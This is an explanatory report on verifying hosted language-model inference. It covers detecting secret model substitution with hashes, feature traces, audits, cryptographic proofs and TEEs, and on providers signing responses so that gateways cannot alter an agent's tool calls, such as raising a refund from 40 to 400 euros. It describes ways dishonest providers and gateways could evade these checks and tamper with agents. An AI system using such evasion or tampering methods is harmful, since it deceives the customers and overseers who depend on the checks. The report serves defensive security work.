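TOPLOC, a system from 2025, uses a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar results for similar inputs. An ordinary digest wouldn't work, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. A verifier with the same weights runs the model on the recorded prompt and answer, computes its own hashes and checks that they are close enough to the originals. The check can reveal a change of model, prompt or precision.

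*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains why checking a response is faster than generating it again. The verifier already has the response, so the model can process all its tokens together instead of producing them one at a time. The verifier needs the model's weights, though, so customers can use TOPLOC to check open models but not closed ones.

### Why the provider has to commit first

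In an earlier system called SVIP, the verifier receives the answer and then asks for a summary of the model's internal state. A dishonest provider can serve customers with the small model and run the large one only when a verifier asks. The summary then really does come from the large model, but the customer's answer came from the small one.

Ziyang Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, closes this gap by making the provider commit before it knows what the verifier will check. The system uses a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that converts a model's activations into a list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. It works as follows:

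1. For every token, the provider records the 32 strongest features at one agreed layer of the model.
2. It hashes these records into a tree, like the log entries in SCITT, and sends the root with the answer. The hashed data includes digests of the prompt and answer.
3. The verifier picks some tokens at random, and the provider reveals their records, with the hashes that connect them to the root.
4. The verifier compares the features with reference values from the advertised model and rejects the answer if they differ by more than a fixed threshold.

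Ziyang Liu tested 11 substitute models against this system and an SVIP-style check. All 11 passed the SVIP-style check, but this system caught them all. Across the whole study it caught 17 of 17, including small models that Liu had trained to imitate the large model's features. The best imitation still exceeded the threshold by a factor of 2.78, and the training had made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

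The extra work added at most 2.1% to processing time when the provider handled 32 requests together, and 18.5% when it handled one at a time. The largest model tested had nine billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the method would catch the switch from a 70-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. None of the 112 honest runs exceeded the threshold, but a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate as high as 2.6%. At that rate, a provider giving a million honest answers a day would face 26,000 false accusations a day if somebody checked them all.

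A provider can still pass by running both models. It sends the customer the small model's answer, feeds that answer to the large model and commits to the resulting features. On the system in the study, this took 97% as long as honest service, so the provider gained little. The saving could be larger on other systems, because a model can read a finished answer faster than it can write one. TOPLOC's verifier uses the same shortcut.

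### Random audits

IMMACULATE checks whether the recorded logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it chooses one, would have produced the answer the customer received. This makes it harder to commit to one model's activity and send another's answer.

The provider first publishes a commitment to the full-precision version of its model. It sends a commitment to the logits with every answer. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and reveals its identity only after receiving the answer and the commitment. The provider must then prove how far its logits were from those of the full-precision model.

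For this comparison, the full-precision model follows the tokens in the original answer instead of choosing its own. Otherwise a tiny rounding difference could change one word and send the two models off in different directions. The auditor looks at the share of tokens for which the two models' probabilities differ by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What the provider ran as "Llama 3 70B" | Share of tokens above 0.1 |
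|---|---|
| The 70B model in its normal 16-bit format | 0.017% |
| The 70B model quantised to 8 bits | 1.7% |
| The 8B model | 11% |

Guo and colleagues set the limit for a single answer high enough that honest answers would almost never exceed it. At that limit, across all the models they tested, the check flagged 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller substitute, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from a quantised model. No honest answer failed, so they estimated the false-alarm rate by extrapolation and put it below one in 100,000.

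A low detection rate is enough if the auditor asks often. Suppose the provider cheats on a share α of its requests and the check flags a cheated answer with probability d. The chance that it escapes N audits is:

`(1 − α × d)ᴺ`

If α is 10% and d is 1%, about 3,000 audits bring this chance down to 5%. If the provider uses a smaller model and d is 42%, about 70 audits are enough.

Recording the logits reduced the servers' output by 1% at most. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer, but only the audited requests need one. The computers that serve customers need no trusted hardware, but the prototype produces the audit proofs inside a TEE, although Guo and colleagues describe the system as needing no trusted hardware.

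They also assume that the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests to save money. A provider that used the small model for one customer, or for a single refund, would probably escape random audits. If the shop demanded a proof for order 1842 specifically, it would have a fair chance of exposing the 8B model but would usually miss quantisation. It would have to request the proof before the provider deleted the logits.

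### Proving the whole computation

A cryptographic proof can show that particular weights produced a particular answer to a particular prompt. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, then computes a proof along with the answer. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights, repeating the computation or trusting special hardware. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it also keeps the weights secret.

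Such proofs used to be practical only for small models. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, took about 104 seconds on 32 processor threads. Two systems from November 2026 handle far larger models on graphics processors. Anthropic published FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents as a way to detect a model secretly substituted by a routing service, among other uses. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a second system and compares the two:

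| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | Qwen models with about 32 billion |
| Tokens of context | 1,024 | Up to 16,384 |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| What a proof checks by default | One token | The whole answer, including where it stops |
| Are the weights hidden? | Yes | No |

FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but Solberg measured this against a special version of the model, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

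For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens on one graphics card. Solberg puts the cost of a request of that length at 6.4 US cents. That is far too much to pay for every chatbot reply, but a shop might pay it before refunding 400 euros, if it could wait a minute and a half for the proof.

Proof systems differ in what they check. By default, FlashProve checks that one token was the model's most likely choice. It doesn't check the randomness that providers usually use to pick tokens, and it accepts a truncated answer as complete. Sable checks every token, the random choices, and where the answer stops. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal all of a closed model's weights.

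Both systems also prove the calculations of a slightly different model from the one providers normally run. Ordinary models use decimal numbers whose rounding depends on the chip and on which other requests it is handling, but a proof needs a calculation with one exact result, so both systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Sable's converted model chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's disagreed with the original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. A provider can serve the converted model and accept some loss of quality, or serve the original and sometimes fail to prove an honest answer.

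### Proving only parts of it

Song avoids the conversion by proving randomly chosen pieces of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding. This catches a provider that runs a different model, because every piece is then wrong. With the default settings, however, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song's guarantee doesn't cover small changes made to the output after an honest computation, such as changing 40 euros to 400, which alters only a token or two.

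*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that takes even less computation. The provider commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and later reveals some randomly chosen paths through the network. The client can check these paths in 12.44 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, an earlier full proof system, took 388.3 seconds to prove an answer from a 7-billion-parameter model. But the revealed paths include some of the weights, which the developer of a closed model would be reluctant to show.

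### Which model is behind the commitment?

Even a perfect proof shows only that the committed weights produced the answer. If the provider committed to a small model under a large model's name, every proof would still succeed. A client of an open model can avoid this by computing the commitment from the published weights. *NanoZK* (2026) therefore has the verifier compare the commitment with the announced model.

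For a closed model, the commitment is a number that outsiders can't interpret. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) examines an extreme case, in which the hidden weights make the computation trivial. An auditor who saw the weights could vouch for them. Or the provider could attach proofs to its published test results. The shop would then know that the model answering its complaints was the one that produced those scores, even if it knew nothing else about the model.

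### Running the model inside a TEE

Wang and Tian put a gateway's software inside a TEE. A provider can also run the model in a TEE, on processors and graphics chips that support it. As in their design, the hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that ties the running program to the key that signs the responses.

The program also has to hash the weights it loads and include the result in what it signs. Otherwise the attestation identifies the software that serves the model but not the model. The attestation also fails to identify the model if the program can accept new weights while running, because the program's own hash would stay the same.

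This adds much less overhead than a proof. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one graphics card with and without this protection. Output fell by about 3% with 64 requests at once and by about 15% with a single request. But the provider needs suitable hardware, and Song notes that the approach doesn't extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips.

In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice as companies that offer models in TEEs. OpenAI said in November that it was testing something similar. These services mainly advertise privacy, but the attestation that customers use to check who can read a prompt also identifies the code that answers it.

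Three failures from November show how that can go wrong. Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed after the Dragos tests. Its breached server ran in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE. At NEAR AI the TEE worked, but the program inside it, SGLang, had no password on a control function for updating a model's weights. An attacker reached a control function of this kind through a second flaw and ran malicious code. Even a correct attestation does not reveal such flaws.

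The third case involved Venice, which passes encrypted prompts to other companies' TEEs. The key for encrypting the answer travelled outside the encrypted part of the request, so anyone who controlled Venice's server could have swapped in their own key and read the answer. Miller writes that four volunteer reviews since March, including one of his own, had missed the flaw. He knows of no professional audit of this software apart from a 2025 audit of one shared component.

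Another weakness is physical access to the chip. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what its H100 chips are meant to resist. A TEE usually protects a customer from someone who has broken into the provider's network. The exclusion is a particular problem if the customer suspects the provider itself, because the provider owns the building, the computer and the chip.

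### What each method adds, and at what price

| Method | What it adds to a signature | What the provider reveals or pays | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Statistical evidence about many answers | Nothing extra, if the weights are public | Quantisation, occasional cheating |
| TOPLOC | A check on one answer | The weights, and about 8% more processing | Closed models can't use it |
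| Feature traces | A check on one answer, fixed in advance | Some internal features, and 2.1% to 18.5% more processing | A provider that runs both models |
| IMMACULATE | Evidence from random audits | Up to 1% of output, and slow proofs for audited answers | Rare or targeted cheating |
| FlashProve | Proof for a chosen token, with hidden weights | 70 to 95 times the work | Random choices and early endings |
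| Sable | Proof for the whole answer | 41 to 50 times the work, and gradually the weights | A misleading commitment, if the weights aren't public |
| TEE | The hardware's statement of which program ran | Special hardware, about 3% to 15% of output, and code that others can inspect | Software flaws and physical attacks |

The 8% for TOPLOC comes from Ziyang Liu's comparison of the systems.

Every commitment in the table still needs the provider's signature. If the provider sent the root of a feature trace unsigned, a gateway could deliver a small model's answer with that model's trace. The check would fail, and the shop would know it had received the wrong model's answer but not whether the gateway or the provider was to blame. If the provider signs the root together with the request and output commitments, the gateway can't substitute another model's answer and trace, and a failed check is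 evidence against the provider.

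## What does signing cost, and why have large providers not adopted it?

In published tests, signing and checking a response took a few milliseconds, while models often take several seconds to generate one. Computing time is therefore unlikely to be why large providers don't sign their responses. They don't seem to have explained their reasons publicly, but other parts of the job look harder, such as managing the keys, dealing with failed checks and getting clients to check signatures at all.

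### The measured costs

Researchers have timed AEX, sign-c, and Wang and Tian's protected gateway. *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports timings for a provider's signature, as part of a system in which gateways prove that they followed agreed rules. In the table, the 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of requests finish.

| Source | What they timed | Result | Conditions |
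|---|---|---|---|
| Guan | Checking | Median of 0.495 to 1.491 ms | One computer and a simulated provider, with 20 runs in each of five scenarios |
| Luo and colleagues | Signing, checking and encryption | Median total of 2.97 ms | Real gateway software, but the researchers' own signer |
| Yao and colleagues | Signing and checking | Averages of 3.84 ms and 2.47 ms | One cloud server, with messages of 256 bytes to 4 KiB |
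| Wang and Tian | Their gateway compared with an ordinary one | 0.442 ms added at the 95th percentile | One computer and a simulated provider, one request at a time, no TEE |

No real provider signed anything in these tests.

Guan's fastest case was a complete response with one signature, and the slowest was a stream that a gateway had edited. The prototype downloaded the public keys again for every response, but from the same computer. A real client would usually keep the keys after the first download, but that download would cross the internet and could take longer than the check itself.

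In Luo and colleagues' test with Claude Opus 4.6, sign-c added about 3 milliseconds to a median response time of 17.8 seconds, or 0.0167%. Signing took 1.96 milliseconds, checking took 0.59, and the rest went to encryption that hides the message from the gateway, which signing doesn't require. The percentage is small partly because the model was slow. The same work would add about 0.3% to a one-second response.

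The signature algorithm itself, Ed25519, took 57 microseconds. Converting and packing the data probably took up most of the signing time. RSA-3072, an older kind of signature, would take about 3.2 milliseconds, 56 times as long as Ed25519.

Wang and Tian measured the latency of a gateway that encrypts, enforces a contract and signs a close-out. With 32 simultaneous requests, its 95th percentile latency was 4.215 milliseconds, compared with 2.727 for the ordinary gateway. When the simulated provider sent 128 chunks instead of one, the added time rose from 0.336 to 2.101 milliseconds. On Amazon's TEE, the client also had to check the hardware's attestation and set up an encrypted session. Each step took between four and five milliseconds, once per session.

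### From one computer to a large provider

Signing takes a tiny amount of computing and network traffic compared with what it takes to run the models. A provider that sends 10,000 responses a second, or 864 million a day, would need about 20 processor cores if signing each response occupies a core for the 1.96 milliseconds that Luo and colleagues measured. A sign-c signature with its metadata takes up 373 bytes, which would add about 320 gigabytes of traffic a day.

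The extra computing would matter more for gateways, because they do so little for each request. Wang and Tian's gateway peaked at 10,650 requests a second, 78.9% of the ordinary gateway's 13,500. An operator whose servers were already at capacity would need about 27% more servers. A gateway that only added a countersignature would probably need fewer extra servers, since it wouldn't have to encrypt every chunk.

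False rejections could cost a provider much more than computing. The tests of sign-c could not rule out a false-rejection rate of about 0.4%. At 10,000 responses a second, that rate would mean refusing 40 genuine responses every second, and each refusal would look like a possible attack. The provider's support staff would have to explain these refusals, even when a gateway had caused the mismatch.

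All 30 of Wang and Tian's live requests succeeded, with at most eight running at once, but 30 requests are too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%. Each request took about 3.3 seconds, so no user would have noticed a few extra milliseconds.

None of these tests covered a key in use across many data centres, a change of key during heavy traffic, or a failure of the signing service. A provider would want to know how signing performs in all three cases before telling customers to refuse unsigned responses.

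### Who signs responses now

As of December 2026, no large model provider appears to sign its complete responses in a form that customers can check. In October, Yao and colleagues still had to assume that providers would register keys and sign. The signatures that do exist cover something narrower or come from smaller companies:

| Company or service | What it signs | Who can check the signature |
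|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model's thinking | Anthropic and the clouds that sell its models |
| OpenAI | Images made in ChatGPT | Anyone with suitable software |
| EigenAI | The text of the prompt and response | Anyone with the service's key |
| Phala | A receipt for a response from its TEE | Its customers |
| OpenGradient | Responses that pass through its TEE gateway | Clients that check the hardware's statement |

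OpenAI's image signatures follow C2PA, a standard for recording where pictures and other media came from. Guan points out that C2PA covers the history of a media file, not requests and streams. C2PA wouldn't protect a refund call, but OpenAI's use of it shows that a large provider can manage signing keys that outsiders rely on.

Most companies that sign text either run open models, which many competitors also offer, or sell privacy. A customer who has never heard of them has little reason to trust them, so a signature or a hardware statement is part of what they sell. OpenAI and Anthropic can rely on their reputations and on being the only source of their newest models. This may explain why the small companies started signing first.

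### Signatures on a model's thinking

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's API returns this reasoning in a thinking block with a `signature` field. When an agent runs a tool and sends the conversation back for the next step, it includes the block, and Anthropic's servers check that nobody has changed it.

This check protects Anthropic's model from altered reasoning, but it doesn't protect the shop from an altered refund, because the signature covers the thinking and not the tool call. The shop also has no public key to check the signature with, and Anthropic treats the signature as an opaque value that developers should return without interpreting.

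A dishonest gateway could therefore leave the thinking block unchanged and raise the refund from 40 to 400 euros, and the shop would pay 400. When the agent sent the conversation back, the gateway could change the amount back to 40, so Anthropic would receive exactly what it had sent. The signature on the thinking block would remain valid throughout.

OpenAI and Google have similar fields. OpenAI can return a model's reasoning in encrypted form, and Google's Gemini models return "thought signatures". In both cases, the client receives a value that it can't read and that only the provider can use. The client stores the value and sends it back later so that the model can continue its reasoning.

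These fields show that the large providers already attach protected data to huge numbers of responses. But a provider that checks its own signatures avoids most of the difficulties described so far, because it doesn't have to publish keys, agree on a canonical form with other parties or persuade anyone else to run the check. It also gets the benefit itself, which probably helps to explain why it added the fields.

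### The failure of 23 January

Even this simpler arrangement has failed. Customers can use Anthropic's models directly or through other companies' cloud platforms, including Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) reports that one morning, conversations failed when they moved between Anthropic's service, Bedrock and Vertex because the signatures in their thinking blocks were rejected as invalid.

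Anthropic reported at 05:09 UTC that it had identified the problem. At 05:22 it advised customers not to mix traffic between the platforms, each of which still worked on its own. It announced a fix at 07:32 and said at 07:47 that the problem was solved for new requests. But responses that one of the platforms had issued between midnight and 08:00 could still cause errors if a customer later sent them to another. Anthropic did not give the cause in its incident report.

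Gateway customers were especially exposed because gateways switch to another platform when one is slow or fails. The problem also continued after the fix, because a faulty signature stays in the conversation and the agent sends it again at every step.

The same mistake could be worse with public signatures, because a provider that encourages clients to check them strictly creates a new way to cause an outage. Suppose one cloud began to sign with a key that clients didn't know. Every client that had pinned the old keys would refuse that cloud's responses, including those in conversations that had never moved. Anthropic could repair its own servers in under three hours, but it couldn't update its customers' software.

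### Why a provider might hesitate

Some of the reasons below are inferences by outside researchers and developers, and others follow from how these systems work, but none is a provider's own explanation.

If a shop sends requests in OpenAI's format through a gateway to a Claude model, the gateway has to translate Anthropic's answer into that format. To check Anthropic's signature, the shop would need either the original answer or a canonical form that both formats share. Luo and colleagues designed their canonical form for both formats but haven't tested it on translated answers. Anthropic may also see little reason to help customers who use OpenAI's format to make switching to a competitor easy.

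Luo and colleagues describe the provider's burden as one key pair and one signature per response. A large provider would still have to decide where to keep the private key. If every server has a copy, an attacker can steal the key by breaking into any one of them. If a central service signs everything, a fault there blocks every client that insists on signatures. The provider could give each server its own short-lived key, but would then have many more keys to publish and revoke. If several clouds sell the same model, each cloud needs keys too, and the provider has to trust every cloud.

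**Standards.** The proposals disagree about what to sign. AEX covers the whole response, sign-c covers only the execution contract, and the Flores draft leaves tool calls out of its rules for common streaming formats. A provider that chose one now might have to replace it later. Guan lists what a standard based on AEX would still need: details of key discovery, registries of supported interfaces, guidance for gateways and client software, test data in several programming languages, a public checking library and independent implementations. Audio and other binary responses would need separate rules. Guan describes the work on AEX as engineering and standardisation, with no open cryptographic question blocking it.

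**Liability.** If a model's answer causes a loss, a signature lets the customer prove exactly what the provider sent. The provider's logs may contain the same evidence, but the customer would first have to obtain them. A signature doesn't settle who should pay for the loss, but a cautious legal department might still prefer not to sign every answer. It could also point to the dispute over deniable email, since some customers wouldn't want lasting proof of their conversations either.

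**Resale.** Signing could make an answer worth more to other people, because they could check where it came from. A company that paid for a review of a standard contract could share the signed copy with others, who might then not pay the provider for their own. But people can already copy unsigned answers, and most answers, such as the shop's refund call for order 1842, are useful only to the person who asked. Resale therefore seems a weak reason to leave tool calls unsigned.

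### What providers would gain

Yao and colleagues expect providers to sign in order to protect their reputations and to stop anyone from attributing another model's answers to them. For example, customers of a fake GPT-5 service who receive poor answers from a small model may blame OpenAI, which also loses the sale.

But customers can detect a fake response only if they check for a signature. None of the four agent programs in Liu and colleagues' tests checked whether a response was authentic. A provider that started signing would take on the work immediately, but most of the benefit would come only once agents checked signatures.

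Signatures could help some resellers that a provider would like to shut down, such as those that help people get around regional restrictions. Such a reseller may deliver the real model but currently has trouble proving it. With signed responses, it could show customers that every answer was genuine.

Selling directly to the shop is also a simpler remedy than signing. It removes the gateway that could change the refund and gives the provider a customer of its own. This option doesn't help a shop that needs several providers or can't open an account, but it may weaken the business case for signing.

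Outsiders have asked for signatures several times. A blockchain developer asked OpenAI for them in 2025, and Liu and colleagues appealed to providers in 2026. Luo and colleagues reported the weakness, with a demonstration and a proposed fix, to new-api's developers and to makers of agent software, including Anthropic. Providers can ignore these requests without consequence. A large customer that made signatures a condition of its contract would probably have more influence.

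### What gateways would gain or lose

An honest gateway has trouble showing that it is honest, and publishing its source code isn't enough. When someone poisoned LiteLLM in March, the code on its public GitHub page stayed clean, as *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out, and only the packaged versions contained the malicious code. If providers signed their responses, an operator could invite customers to check every answer themselves. The signatures would also help clear the operator when a provider or a customer's own software had caused the damage.

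Companies that run their own gateway have a similar interest. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that eleven LiteLLM security advisories were added to a public database of Python software flaws on 1 October. A provider's signature would let a company's agents notice if an intruder began changing responses, though it wouldn't fix the flaws themselves.

Signing would also constrain the gateway. If the client used a fresh nonce each time, the gateway could no longer save money by answering a repeated question from a stored copy. It might have to pass on the provider's response in its original format, and it would receive complaints about failed checks.

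Yao and colleagues designed VeriRouter for gateways that also want to keep their instructions and routing rules secret. The gateway commits in advance to its rules for choosing a model and to a list of texts it may add to requests. An independent auditor reads both and endorses the commitments. For each request, the gateway proves that it chose a permitted model and added only texts from the list, without revealing the rules or the texts. The provider's signature shows which request the model received and the answer it gave.

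These proofs take far longer to produce than signatures. On average, the proof of the model choice took 21.92 seconds and the proof of the added text took 4.24 seconds. The gateway can do most of this work while the model is writing. In test conversations where each turn took 28.68 seconds on average, the extra wait was 4.08 seconds when the gateway chose a model for every turn and 0.11 seconds when it kept the same model. The short wait makes this practical for some uses, though the gateway needs a powerful server to produce the proofs. The system also depends on providers signing honestly and doesn't cover gateways that edit responses.

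A dishonest reseller would lose its business if every customer checked signatures. It can't forge them, but it can tell customers that checking causes errors and show them how to switch it off. Some customers will do so because the price is low, and some may suspect what they are buying and not mind. Signing is therefore better at protecting people who want the genuine response than at driving dishonest resellers out of the market.

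### What users would gain

Users have the most to gain from signing, and their other defenses are weak. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports that neither a list of permitted commands nor a second model that reviews each command reliably stopped tampering with coding agents. It concludes that these agents need integrity checks that providers support.

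sign-c did much better in its own test. On AgentDojo, it reduced successful tampering from 74.6% to zero, and the agent still completed 80.9% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 87.2% without an attacker or a defence.

Users have to install software and put up with occasional refusals, and they get no visible benefit unless a gateway misbehaves. Most users won't install it themselves. If the makers of agent programs built the check in and turned it on by default, users would be protected without having to understand it. OpenAI and Anthropic each make one of the agent programs that Liu and colleagues tested, so either company could sign its models' responses and check the signatures in its own coding agent without waiting for anyone else to write client software.

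### A plan that starts with incentives

*Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, treats adoption as part of the security problem. It argues that a workable defence has to suit users, gateways and providers, and that detecting bad gateways isn't enough. The proposal combines existing mechanisms and introduces them in phases, each of which should immediately benefit whoever adopts it. A prototype that works with LiteLLM kept the gateway useful and gave users more privacy, with acceptable overhead.

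The phased approach addresses a difficulty with signing, which is that the provider bears the burden first and the user benefits only after installing a check. The prototype is weaker evidence about providers, because more privacy gives users a reason to adopt a system but doesn't show that a provider would agree to sign anything.

A phased introduction of response signatures might look like this:

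1. A provider signs its responses, and existing clients ignore the signatures. Anyone who stores them has better evidence in a dispute.
2. Gateways pass the signatures on unchanged, and honest ones advertise that they do.
3. Clients check the signatures but only report failures. Providers and gateways learn how often honest responses fail, and fix the causes.
4. Clients pin the provider's key and refuse unsigned tool calls that could do harm, such as refunds.

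The third step would provide the false-rejection figures missing from the laboratory tests. Until the fourth step is taken, a dishonest gateway could still remove the signatures and change the refund, though a client's report of the missing signature would serve as a warning.

Xie and colleagues don't think users or gateway operators can count on providers to build new interfaces for them. They put the gateway in a TEE instead, as Wang and Tian do. This gives users some protection now, but they must trust the hardware and the gateway's code. It also makes signing by providers less urgent, which could delay it further.

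### Can one provider start alone?

A user can't adopt sign-c unless a provider does too. If no provider signs, the user has no signature to check, and the user's own software can't produce one because it sees the response only after it has passed through the gateway. Luo and colleagues write that a single provider or a single user could adopt sign-c in isolation, but their paper explains elsewhere that the provider has to sign and the client has to check.

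A provider gets a small benefit from signing even if no clients check the signatures. Customers who keep them can later show what the provider sent, and the provider can use them to answer a false accusation. But unchecked signatures would not stop an altered refund.

The claim holds up better for one provider and one of its customers. Suppose provider A signs its tool calls and providers B and C don't. The shop pins A's key and accepts refund calls only from A. The shop is then protected from the first day, whatever B and C do and even if every other customer ignores the signatures.

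Signing takes away some of the flexibility that led the shop to use a gateway. If A goes down, the gateway can still send complaints to B and C for a draft reply, but an employee has to approve any refund. If A's prices rise, the shop can't simply move its refunds to a cheaper provider.

The gateway must also at least preserve the signature, which would be sent in a response header. A gateway that rebuilds responses may discard headers it doesn't recognise. Luo and colleagues ran their own gateway in their experiment. With someone else's gateway, an ordinary software update could remove every signature, and the shop's refunds would stop until the operator fixed the gateway or the shop found another way to reach provider A.
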